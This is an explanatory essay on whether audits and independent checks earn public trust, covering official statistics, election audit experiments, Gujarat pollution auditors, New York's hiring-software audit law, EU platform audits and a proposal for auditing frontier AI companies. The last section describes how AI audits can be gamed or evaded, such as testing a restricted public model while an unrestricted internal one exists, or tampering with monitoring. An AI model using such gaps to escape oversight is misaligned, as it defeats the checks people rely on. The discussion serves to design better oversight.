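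The jump in the index is plain, but the figure of $25 depends heavily on the later steps. Bloom and colleagues publish several alternatives themselves, and dividing each by the budget shows how far the answer can move:

| Share of the rise due to the firing | How long the uncertainty lasted | Lost output | Loss per $1 of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6 percent | One week | $19 billion | $27 |
| 70.4 percent | One week | $73 billion | $104 |
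| 100 percent | One week | $104 billion | $148 |
| 18.6 percent | One month | $84 billion | $119 |
| 100 percent | One month | $450 billion | $639 |

*The 70.4 percent share comes from comparing the number of articles about McEntarfer with the number about Kugler.*

These alternatives all exceed $27, and Bloom and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but other reasonable choices would lower it. Factory output swings more than the rest of the economy, and the 2016 study found that employment fell by only 0.35 percent. If total output fell by the same percentage, the loss would be about $9 per dollar. The 1.1 percent was also the drop at its deepest, but the calculation applies it to a full year's output, as if the drop lasted all year. Trump had announced new tariffs on dozens of countries the evening before the firing, so an article that mentioned both uncertainty and weak jobs figures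 may have been about trade. If the index rose mainly because the firing was a big story, and few businesses changed their plans, the loss could be close to zero.

Even if the estimate were correct, another dollar for the BLS would not necessarily bring $25 of benefit. The losses in this calculation came from a president's decision, which a larger budget would not have prevented. Groshen, one of the paper's four authors, used to run the bureau, and McEntarfer commented on a draft. Both know the agency well but are not neutral judges of its value. The paper better supports the modest claim that attacking an honest statistician can do harm even if nobody changes a figure.

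### Britain's unemployment rate

In Britain, the unemployment rate, one of the country's most important statistics, became unreliable even though the safeguards against political interference held. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculates the rate from its Labour Force Survey, which asks households whether anyone is working or looking for work. After the pandemic, the share of households that answered fell below 20 percent. The ONS stopped publishing the standard figures in October 2023 and used experimental ones based partly on administrative records until early 2024. The Bank of England had to set interest rates without a reliable count of the unemployed.

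Low response rates matter because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 4 percent of the workforce is unemployed, and 90 percent of employed people answer the survey but only 80 percent of unemployed people do. The survey would show 3.6 percent unemployment. If the response rates were 20 percent and 10 percent, the gap would still be 10 points, but the survey would show 2 percent unemployment.

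Statisticians can correct for nonresponse if they know who is missing, for example by giving more weight to answers from young men when too few of them respond. Response rates alone are therefore a poor guide to accuracy. Johnson cites research suggesting that serious bias may not appear until fewer than 30 percent of people answer. The US household survey's response rate fell to a record low in November 2025, but was still 64 percent. Yet another study he cites compared the survey with tax records and found that it has overstated incomes since 2020, even though its response rate is high by British standards.

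The British government asked Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, to find out what had gone wrong at the ONS. In his review, published in June 2025, he attributed most of the problems to the office's own choices. He found that its leaders had been more interested in new and ambitious projects than in maintaining the basic surveys, and had been reluctant to hear bad news from their staff. He recommended splitting the top job between a chief statistician and someone to run the organization.

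An outsider who checked only whether ministers had interfered would have found nothing wrong and trusted a bad figure. Britain has a separate regulator that can withdraw its approval of official statistics, and it did so for the survey's estimates, but only after the ONS already knew about the problem. The same board also oversees both bodies. The ONS deserves some credit for suspending its headline figure, since a less honest office could have kept publishing it.

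### Measuring the same thing twice

Outsiders also helped expose the extent of the British problem. In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, used tax and population data to estimate that the survey might be missing about 930,000 workers. Nobody at the ONS had lied, but a rival measurement can reveal an honest mistake just as well as a fraud.

Rival measurements are most useful when nobody can control all of them. Argentina's government replaced INDEC's staff and fined consultants in Buenos Aires, but it had no power over a researcher at an American university and little over provincial governments, which answered to their own voters. To hide the true inflation rate, it would have had to silence all of them, because a single honest measurement was enough to raise doubts.

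The measurements also have to come from different data. Goldman makes the same point about experts who copy one another. ADP regularly adjusts its jobs figures to match a fuller official count based on employers' tax filings, so an error in that count would appear in both ADP's figures and the official ones. Cavallo used INDEC's old methods but collected his own prices, so his index could expose false prices but not a flaw in the methods.

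Rivals can also be biased. A consultant may attract more clients by reporting an alarming inflation rate, and an opposition politician certainly prefers one. Cavallo's results from the other four countries are therefore important, because they show what his method produced where there was no scandal to uncover.

Outsiders cannot produce their own version of some official statistics. Anyone can record the price of milk, but only the Greek government had the accounts of Greek ministries and hospitals. Private economists could suspect that the reported deficit was too low, but they could not recalculate it. In July 2010 the European Union's governments gave Eurostat stronger powers to inspect a country's accounts when it suspected misreporting, after refusing to do so five years earlier.

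## Polls and survey experiments on what changes public trust

If trust followed performance, Americans' confidence in their elections would have changed slowly over the past six years, because the methods of counting votes changed slowly. Instead it swung sharply, and in opposite directions for the two parties. Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026) gives the results of four surveys, each taken some months before a November election:

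| Survey | President | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Trump | 59 | 75 | 46 |
| August 2022 | Biden | 64 | 46 | 81 |
| July 2024 | Biden | 61 | 47 | 77 |
| July 2026 | Trump | 55 | 55 | 58 |

*Percent very or somewhat confident that the coming election would be fair and accurate. Each party includes independents who lean toward it.*

Between the first two surveys, Republicans' confidence fell 29 points and Democrats' rose 35. The presidency had changed hands, and Donald Trump had told his supporters that Democrats stole the 2020 election from him. A change in the ballot scanners could not explain both shifts, because voters of both parties use the same ones.

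### Who holds power

The simplest explanation, that people trust elections when their own side is in office, fits the first three surveys well but the fourth only partly. Trump was president again in July 2026, yet Republicans were 20 points less confident than in April 2020. Many of them still believed his claim that he had won in 2020. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 68 percent of Republicans thought Trump had received more votes than Joe Biden, while 19 percent thought Biden had received more. Georgia's hand count and the Arizona review had both put Biden ahead more than four years earlier, though some of these Republicans may never have heard of either.

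A larger series from the University of California, San Diego, also fits the explanation at first, but its later results do not. In *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024*, Kousser, Prather and colleagues (2026) asked eligible voters whether they were confident in the nationwide vote count. Just before the 2024 election, 89 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans were. Within days of Trump's victory, confidence had fallen to 77 percent among Democrats and risen to 82 percent among Republicans. About a year later, it was down to 64 percent among Democrats and 65 percent among Republicans. The 17-point Republican drop came while their party held the White House and both houses of Congress. Part of that drop may come from the question, which was first about the count in an election their party had just won and later about a count that had not happened yet.

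The United States is another exception in Gallup's international polls. Vigers and Ray (2026), in *U.S. Trust in Elections Diverges From Global Pattern*, report that it is the only country where people who disapprove of the leadership are the most confident that elections are honest. Chalfant (2026), in *Trump haters are more confident in election integrity, poll finds*, reports that 63 percent of Democrats were confident. Democrats can distrust the president and still trust the county officials who count their ballots, while Republicans who believe those officials cheated in 2020 may not trust them even under a president they like.

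People can reasonably trust an election less when the other side is in power. In the Associated Press' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026), a Democrat in Illinois said he feared Republicans would intimidate voters or seize ballots. Trump had tried to expand federal authority over elections, so far without success. The share of registered Democrats confident in an accurate count fell from 75 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in October 2026. Someone who thinks a president is trying to interfere ought to become less confident, even if nothing has changed in her own county.

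People also seem to judge safeguards by who would control them. In 2021, under Biden, most Democrats wanted more federal oversight of their states' elections and most Republicans did not. CBS News found in 2026 that the parties had switched positions.

### After the 2026 vote

Democrats' confidence in elections rose within days of their party winning the November 2026 midterms. The best evidence is States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, because the group, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, questioned the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the vote. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56 to 73 percent. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34 to 39 percent, while independents' confidence hardly changed.

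The audits cannot explain much of this, because when the second round of interviews ended on November 16, Texas had not yet drawn any ballots for its audit and Georgia had not yet certified its results.

Political scientists call this the winner effect, and some of it may be sound reasoning rather than bias. Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Republicans will rig the election. She expects her party to win 70 percent of the time if the election is honest and 20 percent if it is rigged. After her party wins, she should raise her estimate of the chance that the election was honest from 60 percent to 84. Suppose a Republican has the same fear about Democrats, and expects them to win 70 percent of the time if the election is honest and 90 percent if they cheat. After they win, he should lower his estimate from 60 percent to 54. These made-up numbers produce a large rise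 on one side and a small fall on the other, as in the survey. But neither voter has learned anything about whether a scanner in their county misread ballots.

A larger survey by the Pew Research Center, of 7,692 people who voted, shows how wide the gap remained and where it was widest. *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026) gives most of these figures:

| Question | Voted Democratic for the House | Voted Republican for the House |
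|---|---|---|
| Own ballot counted accurately | 98 | 81 |
| Ballots cast at polling places counted as intended | 97 | 76 |
| Elections run well nationwide | 97 | 63 |
| Mail ballots counted as intended | 94 | 44 |

*Percent at least somewhat confident, or who rated the elections as at least somewhat well run.*

*Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) reports that four fifths of Republican voters trusted the count of their own ballots right after their party lost badly. They were much less sure about ballots that other people had cast by mail. Yet people who voted by mail were about as confident about their own ballots (91 percent) as people who voted in person (90 percent). Across both parties, voters also rated elections in their own communities higher (94 percent) than elections nationwide (83 percent).

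People know more about their own polling place than about those in a distant city, so it makes sense for them to be more confident in it. But they have no special knowledge that would make distant elections look bad, and what they hear about those elections comes mostly from politicians and the news. Republican confidence in mail ballots was also about the same as the 41 percent recorded after the 2022 midterms, so four more years of audits had made little difference to it.

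### Central banks and official statistics

Trust in a central bank seems to respond more to results. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell fell from 58 percent in 2020 to 36 percent in 2023, after the worst inflation in four decades. People can see when they shop that prices have jumped, but they cannot easily tell how much of the jump was the Fed's fault, and inflation rose in most rich countries at the same time. A public that sees only the result may punish a central bank for bad luck, as in Barro and Gordon's model.

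Many people also distrust statistics that experts consider honest. Cavallo and colleagues cite a 2008 European survey in which 69 percent of people thought it necessary to know about economic indicators, but only 46 percent tended to trust the official ones. In their own earlier survey of Americans, 32 percent did not trust inflation statistics, and these people expected inflation to be 50 percent higher on average. People who expect too much inflation may make poor decisions about wages and savings.

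### How Argentines read false figures

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues proposed testing trust in AI models by making a model less trustworthy and checking whether people trust it less. Argentina's government unintentionally ran the same kind of test when it falsified its inflation figures. Trust fell, and people's inflation expectations soon diverged from the official rate and followed unofficial estimates.

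That could mean that people ignored the official figures, or that they corrected them. Cavallo and colleagues designed an experiment to tell the two apart. In December 2012, they gave 3,138 Argentines an online survey. Some received no information. The others read that inflation over the past year had been about 10, 20 or 30 percent, according to either an official or an unofficial source. None of the messages was a lie, because the national statistics office published several measures. Its consumer price index was rising by about 10 percent a year, a broader price measure by about 20, and wages, which local economists used as a rough guide to inflation, by about 30. Everyone then estimated the true rate. People who had read nothing put it at 28.3 percent on average, and the others answered as follows:

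| Rate in the message | From an official source | From an unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 28.5 | 26.4 |
| 20 percent | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| 30 percent | 42.1 | 34.8 |

*Average estimate of the true inflation rate, in percent.*

A higher official number led people to give a higher estimate, but they did not take the number at face value. An official 10 percent had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20 percent, and an official 20 percent had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 30 percent. The official index was running about 10 points below the unofficial ones, so respondents seem to have added the missing 10 points.

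The pattern matches a simple model of rational learning, in which

new estimate = (1 − *w* − *v*) × old estimate + *w* × unofficial rate + *v* × (official rate − perceived bias)

The weights *w* and *v* are larger when a source seems more precise. Someone who thinks the official rate is 10 points too low subtracts a perceived bias of −10, so an official 10 percent becomes 20. This correction works only if the government distorts the figures consistently. If it published random numbers, a rational person would set *v* to zero.

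Some of the reaction may not be learning. Based on similar experiments, the researchers think only about half of such an effect is genuine, because people tend to repeat a number they have just seen. That habit could not explain the correction, though, since it would pull estimates toward 30, and they rose from 28 to 42. The unrepresentative sample is a more serious concern. About 61 percent of respondents had a degree, compared with 16 percent of the population, and 24 percent had voted for the president, compared with 54 percent. Her supporters might have trusted the figures more. Reweighting the sample to match the country gave similar results.

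The experiment also suggests that lost trust is hard to win back with good news. Raising the unofficial rate in the message from 20 to 30 percent increased estimates by 5.9 points, while raising it from 10 to 20 increased them by only 2.5. The researchers suspect but cannot prove that years of false low figures had taught people to doubt any low figure, even an independent one. In 2013 the government froze many supermarket prices, and inflation fell by about 5 points on the unofficial measure, but expected inflation rose by a point.

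In the United States, messages about inflation from the Federal Reserve, which many people still trusted, had large effects. *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), by the economists Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber, reports an experiment with nearly 20,000 people. Telling people the Fed's 2 percent target lowered their inflation forecasts about as much as having them read the Fed's whole policy statement. A newspaper article about the same meeting had roughly half the effect. The public apparently needs very little text to learn what a central bank is aiming for. But a central bank that did not intend to meet its target could have published the same sentence, so the message's effect has little to do with whether the bank deserves to be believed.

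### Do audits reassure voters?

Election officials often defend audits by saying they raise public confidence. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on 2,000 Americans in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* They told all participants that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. One group read nothing more, while the other three also read that audits had not changed the outcome. Two of those three groups also read that one state's audit had found a difference in the total vote, 0.02 percent for one group and 1 percent for the other.

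Merely mentioning the audits had no detectable effect on confidence that the right candidate had won (an increase of 0.005, with a standard error of 0.027). The two messages that mentioned a discrepancy raised confidence by 0.060 and 0.055. Among people who read nothing about audits, Democrats scored about 0.45 higher than Republicans, a gap more than seven times the effect of the best message.

These results are weaker than they may look. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.05 from the bare mention. The effect of the 1 percent message loses statistical significance if the analysis includes respondents who failed an attention check. None of the messages clearly increased confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. Still, admitting an error did no harm. Voters may find an audit more believable if it has found an error.

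An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. Among people who scored low on questions about politics, mentioning audits lowered confidence that votes had been counted as intended. Perhaps they took the word "audit" to mean that officials suspected a problem. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the result may be due to chance.

A second experiment asked which features of an audit matter. Each person saw descriptions of two imaginary counties, chose the one whose results seemed more trustworthy, and did this three times. The researchers varied six features at random, which lets them separate the effect of each from the rest. They found that:

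- Publication mattered most. People preferred counties that posted the audit's results publicly, and they were most wary of counties that kept them private.
- Auditing 10 percent of the ballots inspired more confidence than auditing 1 percent.
- The number of discrepancies, which was 0, 10 or 100 ballots, made no consistent difference.
- On average, people preferred an outside contractor to state or local officials. Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, while Democrats trusted them less.

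Jaffe and colleagues trace the last result to the Arizona review and a similar one in Wisconsin, both ordered by Republican politicians. The two parties now disagree about which auditors are independent, so a state that hired a contractor to reassure Republicans could lose the trust of Democrats, even if the contractor did excellent work.

The result on publication is more useful, because publishing an audit's records both reassures people and lets critics look for mistakes. But respondents saw only the words "posted publicly", not the records themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether they would trust a county less after it posted bad ones.

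### Showing people the audit

Two other teams showed people actual material from audits. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes a survey of more than 6,000 Americans just before the 2024 election. Some saw a graphic explaining how one jurisdiction's audit worked, what it found, or both. Others saw a graphic about recycling. Every version of the audit graphic raised confidence in that jurisdiction. The version that explained the process in simple steps raised it most, and the version about results raised it least.

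The effect did not extend to people's own communities, their states or the country, so a state cannot rely on one well-publicized audit to reassure voters everywhere. This limit is reasonable, because an honest count in one county is very weak evidence about another. Independents responded more than supporters of either party.

Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, tested a website where anyone can look through images of the ballots in Leon County, Florida. They divided 2,439 Florida voters into three groups, which saw the website, the audit report from their own county, or neither. The researchers conclude that seeing audit material can raise confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive websites are promising. However, their comparison does not separate the effect of format from that of location, because the website was easier to use than the reports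 but, for most voters, covered a county where they did not live.

A county with a rigged count could publish a graphic as attractive as an honest county's, but it would find it much harder to publish a full set of ballot images that matched its false total. A determined cheat could still fake the images, so someone would have to compare some of them with the paper ballots.

Another approach is to reach people before they hear false claims. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), John Carey and colleagues tested two kinds of message in the United States and Brazil, where Jair Bolsonaro had attacked the voting machines before losing the 2022 presidential election. One warned people that they would hear false claims of fraud and explained how officials protect elections. The other quoted people who had confirmed a result that went against their own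 side. Both raised confidence, the first more consistently. In a further American experiment, the explanation of the safeguards seemed to account for the gain, and the warning did not help. This fits the finding that audit graphics were more persuasive when they showed the process than when they showed the result.

### Too few ballots

Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, asked whether voters would accept the small samples that make risk-limiting audits so cheap. They recruited 105 US residents online and described an imaginary election with about three million voters and a margin of up to 20 percentage points. The survey then had three steps:

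1. Participants read that officials would check a sample of ballots by hand, without learning how many. Asked if this would strengthen their confidence in the result, 70 percent said yes or maybe yes.
2. They stated the smallest number of ballots that officials should check. The median answer was 6.9 percent of all ballots, or roughly 200,000. About one in seven of those who gave a number wanted a full recount.
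3. They learned the true number, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 depending on the margin, and read that the auditors were 99 percent certain of the outcome. Now only 44 percent said that the audit would strengthen their confidence. The share who said it would not rose from 17 to 45 percent.

Republicans liked the audit most at first, but their support fell from 87 to 39 percent, while Democrats' support fell from 66 to 50 percent. The study included only 23 Republicans, so the exact figures mean little. Nearly all participants who ended up with a negative view said the audit's sample of ballots was too small. Some compared it with the total number of ballots, although that total hardly affects how many the auditors need to read.

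The design probably exaggerates the drop. It had no comparison group, and someone who has just suggested checking 200,000 ballots is likely to find 300 disappointing. The explanation was also inaccurate, because a 1 percent risk limit does not make auditors 99 percent certain of the result. Participants could reasonably have felt uneasy if they took it to mean that 1 election in 100 goes to the wrong candidate.

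Even so, the drop is large, and the preference for bigger samples also appears in the experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, which used a better sample of respondents and a different method. There, auditing 1 percent of ballots made people less likely to choose a county. The Texas Senate audit in November 2026 needed about 400 of nearly ten million ballots, so 1 percent would have been about 250 times as many as necessary.

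The most efficient audit is therefore not the most reassuring one. Statisticians have spent years reducing the number of ballots that auditors must read, but each smaller sample sounds less convincing. A comparison audit would have needed only about 50 ballots in Texas. Many voters would probably agree with the commentator who dismissed the Texas audit for checking only a fraction of the votes.

### What the experiments miss

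Most of the audit experiments used hypothetical elections or elections in places where the respondents did not live. Respondents can easily be fair about a contest between Candidate A and Candidate B, but supporters of a real losing candidate have a reason to look for flaws, and they hear from politicians who are doing the same. The effects measured in these experiments may therefore disappear when a defeated president starts making accusations.

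Researchers also usually measure confidence within minutes of the message. The Fed experiment followed people for longer, and the effect on inflation forecasts had largely faded within about six months. The effect of a message about election security might have to last from one autumn until a disputed count two years later, or officials would have to keep repeating the message.

Stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether people will accept a loss. ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026) describes an October poll in which a majority expected a fair and accurate election, but most were not confident that Trump would accept the results if his party lost. A survey can record at most what people say they would do, but in a crisis it matters whether losing candidates concede and their supporters go home. Some respondents may express distrust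 to show which side they are on and then behave as if the result were legitimate, while others may say they are confident until they lose.

The audit experiments compare a sound audit with no audit, or one presentation with another. Hardly any test whether people can tell a good audit from a bad one. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving half the participants a description of a proper random audit and the other half a description of one in which officials chose the ballots themselves, with equally friendly graphics. If both groups became equally confident, the graphics would be producing unwarranted trust. The finding that voters cared little whether an audit found 0 or 100 discrepancies does not settle the question, because they may have sensibly ignored errors too small to matter, or they may not have been paying attention.

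### Making an efficient audit more convincing

In the study by Dalela and colleagues, participants were happiest before they knew how few ballots the auditors read. If officials stopped telling people the number, critics would soon find it and would have a real grievance about the concealment. Officials have several honest alternatives to withholding it.

Election officials could lower an audit's risk limit by reading more ballots than they need to. In Texas, lowering it from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the average sample from about 400 ballots to about 960. This would add little to the total work, because reading ballots is a minor part of an audit in a large state. But the larger sample might not reassure many people. Dalela and colleagues found no clear link between sample size and the change in confidence, and participants who heard a number in the thousands seem to have been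 about as disappointed as those who heard 51. Matching the median participant's wish would mean reading nearly 700,000 Texas ballots, which would take a team more than 11,000 hours at one ballot a minute.

Dalela and colleagues recommend a second option, which is to run many local audits instead of one for the whole state. Each county audit would need to read almost as many ballots as a single statewide audit. If all 254 Texas counties audited a contest with a 12-point margin, they would read up to about 100,000 ballots in total. Reading these ballots could expose a wrong winner in a local race that a statewide audit would not cover. Voters could also see a check on their own county's count, which is where the graphics seemed to work.

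Officials could also announce the expected sample size before the draw, explain how it follows from the margin, and promise to keep checking ballots if the evidence is weak. Saying that they might check 400 ballots or all ten million sounds different from saying that they will check 400. It is also more accurate, since the possibility of a full count is what protects voters from a wrong result.

Finally, someone other than the election office could set the sample size. Most participants told Dalela and colleagues that they would be more confident if it came from an openly published scientific method, independent experts or an agreement among all the competing parties. Because no party knows before the election whether it will lose, each has a reason to insist on an audit that would catch a false defeat. A party that has signed such an agreement would also find it harder to call the sample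 ridiculous afterwards. Officials could also let the losing candidate pick some extra boxes for a hand count. These boxes could not replace a random sample, but they would let him check where he thinks the fraud is.

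## Field studies of auditors, from factories to AI companies

On average, the Americans in Jaffe and colleagues' experiment preferred outside contractors to election officials as auditors. But outside auditors may still depend on the organizations they examine to pay and rehire them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how auditors behave without that dependence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

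Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual arrangement, the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while they estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements, even though the regulator recertified auditors every two years, did not let a firm audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

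The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use him.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which covered proper measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
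- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at factories that had kept the usual arrangement. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| | Factory chooses and pays | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 84.5 | 66.9 |
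| Repeat readings | 55.7 | 61.5 |
| Difference | 28.8 | 5.4 |

*Percent of pollution readings within the legal limit, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.*

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the usual arrangement, many of the false readings were just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Auditors who made up a number apparently chose one that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

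By these figures, a passing report was also stronger evidence of compliance under the new arrangement. Suppose auditors never reported a violation where there was none. Under the usual arrangement, they then passed about 65 percent of the readings that were over the limit, so a pass multiplied the odds of compliance by only about 1.5. Under the new arrangement, they passed about 14 percent of such readings, so a pass multiplied the odds by about 7.

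Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the factory had not hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories polluted less after the reports became more accurate. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new arrangement than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Accurate reports would probably have changed much less if the regulator had ignored them. The size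 of the average effect is uncertain because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group contributed to it. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show what a common fund would achieve by itself, because every factory in the new arrangement got the whole package, including a much higher fee. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe an auditor paid from the common fund unless someone might repeat his measurements. Repeat checks would do less if factories could still choose auditors known to be lenient. There is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, since the pollution levels auditors reported jumped just when it began.

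The researchers took their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. But legislators kept the usual arrangement when they began to require audits of algorithms a few years later.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses software to score or screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the software.

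The auditor compares how often different groups advance. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the men's, or 0.8. US federal agencies have used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for these audits as a job seeker would. In the autumn of 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers could confirm audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

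The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. The law also covers software only if it largely determines the decision, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each employer judges whether its own software meets this test. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others should have complied.

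The published results looked excellent, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several said some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio may face a discrimination lawsuit, while the city's fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day. If employers with bad results don't publish them, a good published result is weak evidence, like the drug companies' studies in Goldman's example. Wright and colleagues say their data fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

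A larger collection looked less favorable. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in a paper that is also called *Auditing the Audits*, analyzed 116 audits by 11 auditors and found that 53 percent included at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so this does not contradict the earlier result, and it shows that some employers do publish unfavorable figures. But the good figures were often unreliable too:

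- In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants had belonged to one group. This is an extreme assumption. If they resembled the other applicants, the figure falls to 28 percent.
- Employers may pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.
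- At least one auditor used a random-number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores favor no group, so that audit would look the same whether the software was fair or biased.
- One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed one.

The law's rules leave room for these practices. They let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). The auditor may also have little choice, because most employers lease their software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's code or training data.

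The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a software vendor's blog. The comptroller's review was the only repeat check of the kind used in Gujarat, and it came more than two years after the law took effect.

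The agency had relied on complaints, but received only two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know about, and when investigators called the city's helpline about the law, operators directed only three of 12 calls correctly. According to the comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and starting more reviews on its own initiative. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council also ordered a study of how such software affects employees.

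About three in ten of the Gujarat factories also filed no audit in a given year, but the pollution regulator knew which ones and could ask why. New York City has no list of employers that use hiring software and does not collect the audits in one place.

### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

Companies have less freedom to exempt themselves under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to be audited for compliance with it. The European Commission designates these platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) lists the act among several laws that require audits, but says that what it means to "audit" an AI is often vague.

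Under Article 37 of the act, each platform must hire and pay an independent organization to audit it at least once a year. The auditor may not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Large accounting and consulting firms have carried out most of the audits.

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and many of the auditors' overall opinions were "negative", though a single failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. The reports show that auditors will sometimes criticize a client that pays them, at least where the law requires both an audit and its publication. We can't tell from the reports how many violations the auditors missed or excused. Even an auditor on a fixed fee hopes to get next year's contract, and nobody routinely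 repeats a random sample of the tests.

### A plan for auditing AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have mostly chosen what outsiders may examine. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit, in which outsiders use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security.

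They argue that public information is not enough, partly because a company may use its most dangerous systems only internally. It may also have good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as those that would help someone build a biological weapon. Evaluators with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its answers. Those with "white-box" access can also examine the numbers inside the model and change them to see what happens.

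Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers, its security and the way it makes decisions, because an accurate report about one model can be misleading about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the public chatbot, while employees use another version with fewer restrictions.
- The company changes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the audit, so the result no longer applies.
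- Each part of a system is safe by itself, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it carries out a long series of actions.
- The public service is secure, but the model itself is not. A thief who copies the model can run it without the company's safeguards.

No single audit would cover all this in depth, so the plan defines four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how thorough an audit was and how far readers can rely on it.

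| Level | Time and access | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests and some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system, assuming the company told the truth | Abilities that are hard to find, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; deeper access to models, internal records, staff interviews | The company did what it said in the areas checked, and the models tested are the ones in use | Problems in areas not checked, long-running or skillful fraud |
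| 3. High | Years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden a major training run, and most other concealment would have come to light | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
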